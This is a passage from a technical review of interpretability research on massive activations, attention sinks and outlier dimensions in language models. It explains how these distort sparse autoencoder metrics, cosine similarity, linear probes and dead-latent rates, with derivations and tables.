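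The first token aligns with $s$ so reliably because it can attend only to itself. Each attention block therefore acts as a fixed linear map at that position, and these maps turn the vector toward $s$ in every prompt. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item of seven models in first position, and over 98% of the items spiked in each model (31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B). The exceptions were mainly rare characters from low-resource scripts, whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

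Delimiters develop massive activations in more steps than the first token does. Their embeddings point in almost the same direction as RMSNorm's learned scaling parameters, so their vectors are larger than those of other tokens after normalization. Early attention heads at those positions then attend mostly to the delimiter itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself.

Normalization gives later blocks nearly the same input vector for all these tokens. It divides each vector by its length, which the few huge entries determine, so the other entries shrink toward zero. In Llama 2 7B, the cosine similarity between spiking tokens approaches 1 after block 4. Attention heads can use this nearly constant vector as a sink.

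### Disagreements about the trigger

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the step that leaves out the gate. That step assumes SiLU passes its input through unchanged, in which case the vectors before and after it would have a cosine similarity and a length ratio of 1. On the first token, they measured a cosine similarity of 0.97 and a length ratio of 0.81 in Llama 2 7B, but only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.30 and 0.12 in QwQ-32B. They consider the assumption approximately true for only one of the six models they examined, Llama 2 7B.

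Their own explanation rests on a single dimension of the block's input. In Llama-3.2-1B this is dimension 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 there, and none of its other entries was larger than 2 in size. Write the input as $x e_i + \bar h$, where $x$ is the value in dimension $i$ and $\bar h$ holds everything else. As $x$ grows,

$$F(x e_i + \bar h) = x^2 \sum_{j:\,G_{ji}>0} G_{ji}\,U_{ji}\,w_j + o(x^2),$$

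where $G$ and $U$ stand for $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$, $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and $o(x^2)$ collects terms that grow more slowly than $x^2$. The gate keeps only the hidden units that have a positive weight on dimension $i$. In Llama-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 hidden units accounts for 99.98% of the sum's energy, and its column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ already has the shape of the massive activation.

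Mao and colleagues fed random vectors to the block. The output spiked when they moved the largest value into dimension 894, but not when they moved it into dimension 0 or 1742. This is good evidence that a large value in dimension 894 is enough to make the output spike.

Something in the first token's vector besides this dimension probably helps to set off the block. In their example, ordinary tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 in this dimension and did not spike. Yet when they overwrote the first token's value, attention to that token stayed at its usual level for every value down to −2.5, and had dropped by the time the value reached −7.5. They report that the massive activation survives and disappears along with this attention.

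Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, give normalization a larger role. They found that the massive activation in Qwen3-4B appears in one layer. The RMSNorm before that layer's feed-forward block enlarges the first token much more than the others, because the token's large entries coincide with large learned scaling factors. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying. This doesn't really contradict the quadratic form, since Sun and colleagues fold the same scaling factors into the weights that follow. The "single layer" is more doubtful as a general rule, because Sun and colleagues list the feed-forward blocks of two layers, the fourth and fifth, for Qwen2.5 7B.

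In all three accounts, an early feed-forward block strongly amplifies one kind of input and writes a nearly constant vector. Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, provide some causal evidence that the direction of a token's vector determines whether it spikes. In a Llama model fine-tuned to transcribe speech from audio and video, they turned a spiking token's vector toward that of a nearby ordinary token while keeping its length, and the spike disappeared. When they turned an ordinary token's vector toward the BOS token's, a spike appeared.

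### How one token dominates the variance

One very long vector is enough to make a whole sequence look one-dimensional. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved this with a short theorem. Stack the token vectors of a sequence as the rows of a matrix $X$. Let $M = \|x_0\|^2$ be the squared length of the long token, $R$ the total squared length of all the others, and $\theta_i$ the angle between $x_0$ and $x_i$. Define the alignment

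$$\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i \neq 0} \|x_i\|^2 \cos^2\theta_i,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Then the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $X$ satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R.$$

By definition, $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest value of $\|Xv\|^2$ over all unit vectors $v$. Choosing $v$ along $x_0$ gives exactly $M + \alpha R$, so $\sigma_1^2$ is at least that large.

The total squared length is $M + R$, so the share in the top direction is at least $(M + \alpha R)/(M + R)$. In a sequence of 512 tokens where one has length 3,000 and the rest have length 30, $M$ is 9,000,000 and $R$ is 511 × 900 = 459,900. Even if every other token is at right angles to the long one ($\alpha = 0$), the top direction holds at least 9,000,000 / 9,459,900, or 95.1%, of the total. Principal component analysis subtracts the mean vector first, but this changes little because the long token moves the mean by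 only about 6. PC1 therefore essentially describes one token. The guaranteed share is smaller in longer contexts, falling to 83% with 2,047 ordinary tokens.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the causal claim in Llama 3 8B. They stopped the first layer's feed-forward block from writing to the BOS token and changed nothing else. Entropy, which is near zero when almost all the squared length lies in one direction, normally falls to 0.02 bits but stayed at 0.4–0.5 after the ablation. (They call the quantity normalized entropy elsewhere, so these numbers may be fractions of the maximum rather than bits.) The sink rate, the share of heads that give the BOS token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from 0.85–1.0 to 0. The BOS vector stayed at most twice as long as the others. Normally it is about a hundred times as long according to their text, or a thousand according to a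 figure caption.

In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activations build up in more than one stage, and ablating a single stage only partly removed the compression. This is another reason to doubt that one layer is responsible in every model.

### Measured effects on sparse autoencoders

The best-documented damage is to the score that people use to judge SAEs. Delisle and Tan split the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) into a part along PC1 and a part for everything else, which they call content:

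$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\mathrm{content}},$$

where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the reported error is about $(1 - w_1)$ times the content error. In the 512-token example, an SAE that rebuilt the long token's direction and nothing else would explain about 95% of the variance.

A publicly released SAE for Pythia-160M shows how arbitrary the score can become. It explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token contexts but only 88.1% on 2,049-token contexts, although its content error was almost the same (19.4% and 17.8%). The score fell because the longer contexts contained fewer extreme tokens per ordinary token.

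Massive activations also distort the choice of which SAE latents to study. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much zeroing each one raises the model's loss. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random seed. For 50 latents chosen at random, the number would be 19 to 27.

The cause seems to be that a TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction equally well in many ways. One latent can point along the direction, or two latents can point to opposite sides of it so that their sideways parts cancel, and different training runs produce different combinations. Zeroing one latent of such a pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, and because the token's activation vector is so long, that leftover part is huge. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top latents outside PC1, they reproduced 88–100% of the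 damage.

Their remedy is to subtract the PC1 component before the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recur across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking helped about as much and needs no retraining. It also selected more useful latents. In a task where patching a few latents should switch the model between "is" and "are", latents from the original ranking never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Latents from the corrected ranking had still modest success rates of 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

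Massive activations did little harm to SAEs' reconstruction of ordinary tokens in some models, even though long vectors dominate the squared error. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the extreme tokens removed and compared them with standard SAEs on ordinary tokens only. In GPT-2, content error was 13.4% with the extreme tokens removed and 13.6% for the standard SAEs. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 22.8% and 22.9%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the tokens raised the error from 27.8% to 34.3%, whereas subtracting PC1 lowered it to 23.6%. So for GPT-2, the massive activation mostly distorts the score and the ranking, and the dictionary still reconstructs ordinary text well.

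### Effects derived from the arithmetic

Other problems follow from the size and constancy of these tokens, but the evidence for them is indirect.

**Scale factors.** Researchers often multiply all activations by one number so that their mean squared length is 1. In the 512-token example, the mean squared length is 900 without the long token and about 18,500 with it. Including the long token when computing the factor would scale ordinary tokens to a length of 0.22 instead of 1, and their squared errors would have about one-twentieth the weight relative to a fixed sparsity penalty. A factor based on the mean length is much safer, because the long token raises that mean only from 30 to 36.

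**Mean-pooled probes.** In a 20-token prompt, the token with the massive activation contributes 3,000/20 = 150 to the mean, five times the full norm of an ordinary token. Its activation is nearly the same vector in every prompt, so a probe could absorb the contribution into its offset if all prompts had the same length. But the contribution shrinks as prompts get longer, falling to 60 at 50 tokens. A mean-pooled probe can therefore easily detect prompt length, and may rely on it if length correlates with the label.

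In the closest measurement, Delisle and Tan trained probes on mean-pooled SAE latents for four text classification tasks. Subtracting PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. This is reassuring, but they selected the 20 most informative latents for each probe. That selection may have screened out the problem, and probes on raw activations don't include that step.

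**Patching at the first position.** If two prompts begin with the same BOS token, causal masking makes the residual stream at that position identical in both. Patching it from one prompt to the other therefore has exactly zero effect, however much the model depends on that token. Without a BOS token, the first tokens differ, but their vectors are nearly identical once the massive activation has formed.

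Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the stream, has a similar problem. Adding a vector of length 30 at right angles turns an ordinary token of length 30 by 45 degrees, but turns the long token by only about half a degree. Normalization then removes any change in length. Zeroing the position deletes the spike that the sinks depend on, so a position that looks irrelevant under patching can look critical under ablation.

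### What SAE suites do with the first token

The teams that publish large collections of SAEs know about the problem and mostly keep the extreme tokens out of training. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a suite for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes activations from beginning-of-sequence, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. It multiplies the rest by a fixed number so that their mean squared length is 1. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the same rescaling for Gemma 3. They describe only their changes to the earlier method, so they presumably drop the same tokens. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, exclude beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens and base their scale factor on the mean length of the activations.

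*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the Qwen Team, instead discards activations with extremely large norms, which the team found most often at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. It doesn't give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations, or roughly one token per 128-token context. This reduced the ratio of content error to reported error from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. At layer 30, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing, so the choice of cutoff matters there. The GPT-2 SAEs from Gao and colleagues keep every token and use unit-length scaling instead.

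Whether dropping the first token is enough depends on the model and the tokenizer settings. The table gives PC1's share of the variance, which Delisle and Tan measured on contexts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with BOS | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
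| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with BOS | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the BOS token seems to attract the massive activations, and without it they also appear later in the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that without a BOS token, Gemma 2's massive activations disappear, while Gemma 3's only become smaller. This may be why, in Delisle and Tan's tests, the content error of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs was still about 2.1 times the reported error, even though the tests left out the start and end tokens.

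An SAE that never saw the extreme tokens in training reconstructs them poorly. When Delisle and Tan replaced GPT-2's activations at every position with the output of an SAE trained without these tokens, the model's loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a standard SAE. On unfiltered text, the Qwen-Scope SAEs at layer 7 reconstructed activations less accurately than a constant prediction of the mean would have. Users can avoid this problem by skipping the SAE at those positions, but then the dictionary doesn't represent a token that many heads attend to.

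Excluding specific tokens also misses spikes on other tokens. The Gemma and Llama suites keep delimiters in their training data, and where these spike, they cause the same problems with squared error and variance explained. Fine-tuning can also create spikes. In the speech model, Anand and colleagues found massive activations on the markers around the audio and video inputs and on words of the instruction prompt. These were in the same dimensions as the BOS token's but were absent before fine-tuning, so an exclusion list made for the base model would have missed them.

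## Outlier dimensions, similarity measures and probes

Researchers can avoid many massive activations by leaving out the few tokens that have them. An outlier dimension is unusually large on most or all tokens, so leaving out a few doesn't keep the large values out of the vectors given to a probe or similarity measure.

### Telling outlier dimensions from massive activations

A table of each dimension's mean, variance and kurtosis is usually enough to tell the two apart. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and much higher when a few rare values produce most of the variance. Here are four invented dimensions, measured over a large sample of 512-token texts:

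| Dimension | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: around 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Nearly constant outlier: around 100, standard deviation 1 | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Variable outlier: around 100, standard deviation 30 | 100 | 900 | 3 |
| Massive activation: 1,000 on the first token, ordinary elsewhere | 2 | 1,950 | 510 |

The dimension with the massive activation has the highest variance, although its values are ordinary on 511 of every 512 tokens. When spikes of one size produce nearly all of a dimension's variance, its kurtosis roughly equals the number of tokens per spike, so this dimension's kurtosis of 510 implies about one spike per text.

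The median is a safer way to identify outlier dimensions than the mean, because a rare spike barely moves it. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a largest activation of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. A value of 8,000 on one token in 512 would by itself give its dimension a mean of about 16, so the dimension could be mistaken for a modest outlier dimension.

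### From BERT to current language models

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) identified outlier dimensions from the weights of BERT, an older transformer that fills in masked words. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm that multiplies each dimension by its own learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The paper looked for dimensions whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met this criterion.

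Zeroing these two dimensions' scaling factors and biases in every layer changed only 48 weights but raised the model's loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of dimensions raised it only to 2.31. GPT-2 showed a similar effect. But when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two dimensions before fine-tuning BERT on a task, scores fell by at most 2.9 points, compared with up to 44.1 points when they disabled them afterwards.

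Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called such dimensions "rogue dimensions" and found them in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Rogue dimensions overlap with massive activations, since many of the extreme values occurred at the first position or on full stops. GPT-2 seems to have both, since in layers 2 to 11 the average cosine similarity was above 0.99 between first-position tokens and still 0.62 between tokens at other positions.

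In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ranked the absolute values of all last-layer activations and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value fell in the top 1%. Eight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters had between 4 and 38 such dimensions each. In five of the eight, these dimensions push the model toward predicting very common tokens.

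The evidence is clearest for Pythia-12b, which has 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120. Macocco and colleagues asked it to predict the next token in 50,000 text fragments:

- With the outlier dimensions at zero, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, and the number of different tokens that the model predicted rose from 7,504 to 11,116. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 0.1 points.
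- With everything except the outlier dimensions at zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens and chose "the" 15,272 times. It was still right 4.7% of the time.
- The outlier dimensions added about 5 to the logit of "the" even where the full model predicted "States". The other dimensions added enough to "States" to overcome this.

So the outlier dimensions work much like a fixed bias toward common words. This bias appears earlier in training than the dimensions do. After 500 steps, Pythia-12b already overpredicted words like "the" and "and" but had only one outlier dimension. By step 4,000 it had 38.

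This account doesn't cover every model or layer. Zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy by less than half a point in OPT-13b and Gemma-9b. In StableLM-12b it lowered accuracy by 19 points, but the model then predicted fewer different tokens rather than more. Most last-layer outliers are also not outliers in earlier layers, which probes and SAEs usually read. Outliers may also serve to shrink the rest of the vector, since a large constant entry raises the normalization denominator. Replacing each dimension with its average instead of zero would probably make these dimensions look much less important, because it would keep the constant contribution that zeroing removes.

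### How one dimension dominates cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Take two unrelated tokens whose 768 entries are random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each vector has a squared length of about 768, the dot product is close to zero, and so is the cosine. Now set one dimension to 100 on both tokens. The cosine becomes

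$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 767} \approx 0.93,$$

and a second dimension like it raises the figure to 0.96. The tokens are as unrelated as before. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) contains a lemma to the same effect: two vectors converge in direction as a shared entry grows. The large entries must be in the same dimension, which is exactly what happens with an outlier dimension.

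In some trained models, one or a few dimensions account for almost all of the average cosine similarity between tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.98 between random tokens in layer 11 of XLNet, and a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.89, and three dimensions accounted for 97% of it.

A high average cosine similarity would do little harm if the outlier dimension were constant, because the other dimensions would still determine which pairs are more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore tested how well cosine similarity without the top dimensions predicts cosine similarity with them. After they removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the remaining 767 explained only 2.8% of the variation. After they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the rest explained 23%. For Word2vec embeddings, which don't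 come from a transformer, the remaining dimensions explained over 99%.

Subtracting each dimension's mean fixes a nearly constant outlier, and for a related reason it can prevent dead latents in SAEs. It doesn't fix an outlier that varies between tokens. Suppose the dimension at 100 has a standard deviation of 30. After mean subtraction, two otherwise unrelated tokens that are both 30 above the average have a cosine of 900/(900 + 767), or 0.54. If one is 30 above and the other 30 below, the cosine is −0.54. Also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation makes them all count equally.

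Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same difference when they compared cosine similarities with human ratings of word similarity. Subtracting the mean helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions vary a lot. Standardizing worked best overall. It also removed an apparent decline in quality toward the last layers, which other researchers had attributed to those layers specializing in the training task.

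Standardizing can also go wrong when the sample includes massive activations. The last dimension in the table of invented examples has a standard deviation of 44, almost entirely because of first tokens. Dividing by 44 would nearly erase that dimension's signal on ordinary tokens, so it's better to drop the extreme tokens before computing the standard deviation.

### Which probes depend on scale

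Logistic regression without a penalty doesn't depend on the scale of the activations, because its weights absorb any rescaling. But *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this kind of probe is rarely practical. Labelled activations are often perfectly separable, because a probe may have as many dimensions as examples. The loss then keeps falling toward zero as the weights grow, so there is no finite solution. An L2 (or "ridge") penalty ensures a finite solution, but makes the result depend on scale.

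Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, give a closed form that shows how. For ridge regression, which fits the labels with squared error, and for uncorrelated dimensions, it implies that the penalty multiplies the weight on dimension $j$ by

$$\frac{n v_j}{n v_j + \lambda},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $v_j$ is the dimension's variance and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A dimension with a large variance keeps nearly all of its weight, and one with a small variance can lose most of it.

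A case with two dimensions and 50 examples per class shows how much this can matter:

- The clean dimension averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class.
- The outlier dimension averages 100 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 30, and carries no information about the label. In a sample of this size, the two class averages will typically differ by about 6 purely by chance.

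A difference-of-means probe uses the vector from one class average to the other as its direction. Here that is (6, 2), with the outlier dimension first. On new examples, the clean dimension separates the classes' average scores by 2 × 2 = 4, but the outlier dimension adds noise with a standard deviation of 6 × 30 = 180, so the probe does barely better than chance.

For ridge regression with $\lambda$ = 1,000, the outlier dimension keeps 99% of its weight and the clean one keeps 11%. The next table gives the resulting AUROC on new data. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

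| Probe | Raw activations | Standardized activations |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Ridge, λ = 1,000 | about 0.9 | 0.997 |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.997 |
| Difference of means | 0.51 | 0.997 |

The ridge probe gets worse as the penalty grows because its direction approaches the difference of means. Only the outlier's variance harms the probes, because the constant 100 cancels in the difference of means and the intercept absorbs it in the regressions.

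Nearest-neighbour methods, which label an example by the labels of the closest training examples, have no weights to adjust. In this case, the average squared distance between two examples is 1,800.5 if they share a class and 1,804.5 if they don't. Standardizing changes these averages to about 2.4 and 5.6.

It is hard to say how often this happens in practice, because published comparisons tend to change the estimator and the scaling together. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares logistic and difference-of-means probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but describes standardization only for the logistic ones. The logistic probes were better at detecting deception and high-stakes requests, and the difference-of-means probes were better at detecting sycophancy. Gao and colleagues compared a standardized ridge probe with a raw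 difference-of-means baseline. Over six models and six datasets, the baseline's accuracy was about 7 points lower averaged over layers and 4 points lower at the best layer.

Outlier dimensions may explain some of that gap, but another of their results suggests that the problem was milder than in the two-dimensional case. When they repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the training data, the difference-of-means directions changed less on average than the ridge directions did. If noise in a few large dimensions had determined the difference-of-means directions, they would probably have changed more. This is only weak evidence, since the reduced training sets still overlapped heavily.

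### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare probes with each other. If a probe trained on factual statements and another trained on ethical ones have nearly orthogonal weight vectors, it is tempting to conclude that the model represents the two kinds of truth separately. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that this inference is unsafe and propose a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

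$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. For example, the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. If the data has variance 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation, the Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The probes' weights differ only in the dimension that hardly varies, so the probes rank examples almost identically.

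Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with several datasets of true and false statements and of honest and dishonest answers, and tested each probe on the other datasets. The Mahalanobis cosine between a probe and one trained on the test dataset predicted the first probe's AUROC on that dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, including heavy-tailed and skewed distributions, R² ranged from 0.957 to 0.999 for Mahalanobis cosine and from 0.012 to 0.553 for ordinary cosine.

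Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, extended the result to other layers, two smaller models, gender classification and standard language benchmarks. R² was at least 0.93 in all eight conditions. They also explained the straight line. Let $s$ be the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within a class. If the classes are equally common and the scores within each are normally distributed, then

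$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The approximation holds when the best possible probe separates the target classes very well. Both curves rise steeply near zero and then flatten, and the bends almost cancel when one plots AUROC against the cosine. At $s = 1$ the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at $s = 2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92. The straight line 0.5 + 0.56 × cosine gives 0.75 and 0.90.

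The way the measure works makes the R² of 0.98 less surprising. For balanced classes, $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ is exactly the correlation between a probe's score and the true label. A nearly perfect reference probe is a close substitute for the labels, so the measure mostly reflects how well the transferred probe's scores track them. It also needs labelled data from the target domain, which could be used to compute the AUROC directly. The relationship is weaker when the reference is a difference-of-means probe (R² = 0.79). The result is more useful as a warning that a low ordinary cosine between two probes is weak evidence about whether they detect the same thing.

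Outlier dimensions are probably not the main reason ordinary cosine fails here. Ying and colleagues tried a version of the measure that uses each dimension's variance but ignores correlations between dimensions. If a few dimensions with unusual scales were the problem, this version should have fixed most of it. Instead, R² fell from 0.980 to 0.438 on the truthfulness data and from 0.936 to 0.002 on the language benchmarks, no better than ordinary cosine.

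### A mismatch that survives the usual corrections

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, reached a similar conclusion about nearest-neighbour methods. They had three chat models play 30 characters in 15-turn conversations and recorded the residual stream just before each reply. They tried to identify the character from a single activation vector, using either a linear probe or the vector's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. They scored each method by AUROC, averaged over the 30 characters.

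| Model | Linear probe | Cosine neighbours | Cosine neighbours in a 10-dimensional subspace from the probe | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.972 | 0.771 | 0.909 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.733 | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.618 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.804 | 0.574 | 0.709 | 0.205 |

Outlier dimensions don't seem to cause the gap between the first two columns, because correcting for them doesn't close it. Subtracting the mean changed the cosine scores by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 of the top principal components left them unchanged or slightly lower. The gap also doesn't increase with the similarity of random pairs, shown in the last column, since Mistral has the least similar random pairs and the largest gap.

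Sun and colleagues say that the mismatch persists after all standard corrections, but their list omits standardizing each dimension before computing the cosine, which Timkey and van Schijndel had found to work best. In a similar control, Sun and colleagues standardized the activations, kept the top principal components and ran the cosine method on those, and the scores were no better than on the raw activations. This makes it less likely that standardizing alone would close the gap, though keeping at most 50 components also discards a lot of information.

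The mismatch also depends on the task. On single-sentence sentiment classification with the same three models, the probe's lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.09, and projecting onto the probe's subspace barely helped or made things worse. A likely explanation for the mismatch in the conversations is that most of the variation between activations is unrelated to the character. The probe can filter out that variation, and much of the information it uses lies in ten directions. Cosine similarity includes all 4,096 dimensions, so the unrelated variation can outweigh the variation due to character even if no single dimension is an outlier.

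## Outlier dimensions and dead features in sparse autoencoders

A linear probe can absorb a constant outlier dimension into its offset, and a sparse autoencoder could do the same with its bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$. In some models, however, training adjusts this bias so slowly that most latents never activate. These dead latents, also called dead features, take up space in the dictionary but represent nothing.

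Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on language, vision, protein and genomic models, usually with 8,192 latents, of which 64 could be active per token. Almost no latents were dead in GPT-2, compared with 72% in AlphaFold3. The type of model can't fully explain this difference, because the share of dead latents also varied within models. In ESM3, a protein model, it fell from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

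The bad layers all had nearly constant outlier dimensions. Simon and colleagues found that most latents in these layers were dead at initialization. They had first suspected that the outlier dimensions gradually disrupted training.

### A constant part and a varying part

At initialization the biases are zero, so latent $i$ receives the input $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is a random direction of length 1. Write $\mu$ for the mean activation vector. The input then splits into two parts:

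$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension gets about +10 from it on every token, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10. The signal has a standard deviation of about 1, so it almost never changes the sign of either latent's total input.

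Outlier severity measures how strongly the shifts dominate:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. When γ is large, a latent in a TopK SAE can be dead for either of two reasons:

- It is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that its input stays below zero on every token.
- It is dead by TopK if its input is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. The latents with the largest positive shifts fill the $k$ places on nearly every token.

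### The death rate as a function of γ

The projection of a random unit vector onto a fixed vector is approximately normal. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents, and the signal has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens. Simon and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it never activated on $N$ = 100,000 tokens. The largest of that many normal values is typically about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N) = 4.26$ standard deviations above the mean. A latent is dead by ReLU if even a signal of that size can't lift its input above zero, which happens when its shift is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. The fraction of such latents is

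$$P_{\mathrm{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, and the number of outlier dimensions doesn't matter as long as the mean vector has the same length. For example, ten outlier dimensions with means of 316 have the same effect as one with a mean of 1,000.

For death by TopK, the input has to clear a higher bar than zero. When γ is large, the ranking depends almost entirely on the shifts, so the bar is the shift that only $k$ of the $n$ latents exceed. It lies $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, which is 2.42 for $k$ = 64 and $n$ = 8,192. This gives

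$$P_{\mathrm{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

This formula counts every latent that never reaches the top $k$, including those that are dead by ReLU.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Φ(−4.26) = 0.001% | Φ(−1.84) = 3.3% |
| 5 | Φ(−0.85) = 19.7% | Φ(1.57) = 94.2% |
| 20 | Φ(−0.21) = 41.6% | Φ(2.21) = 98.6% |

As γ grows further, the share of latents that are dead because of the ReLU approaches 50%, since half of all random directions point away from the mean. The total share of dead latents approaches 99.2%, because only 64 of the 8,192 ever activate.

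The TopK formula is accurate only above about γ = 3, so the 3.3% in the first row is unreliable and probably too low. At small γ the signal also affects the ranking, which raises the threshold by a factor of about $\sqrt{1 + 1/\gamma^2}$. Including this factor gives roughly 20% at γ = 1, but changes the figure at γ = 5 only from 94.2% to 94.7%.

### A planted offset, and the offset in standard simulated data

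To test the mechanism, Simon and colleagues generated 50-dimensional data in which each sample was a sum of 5 out of 100 known feature directions. They added a constant to one dimension and varied it so that γ ran from about 1 to 50. The number of dead latents rose at every step, and death by ReLU closely followed the formula. In another experiment, they kept the constant at 50 and varied the spread of the data. The death rates lay on the same curves, so they depend on the ratio of offset to spread, not on the size of the offset alone. This is strong causal evidence for the mechanism, since nothing else in the data changed.

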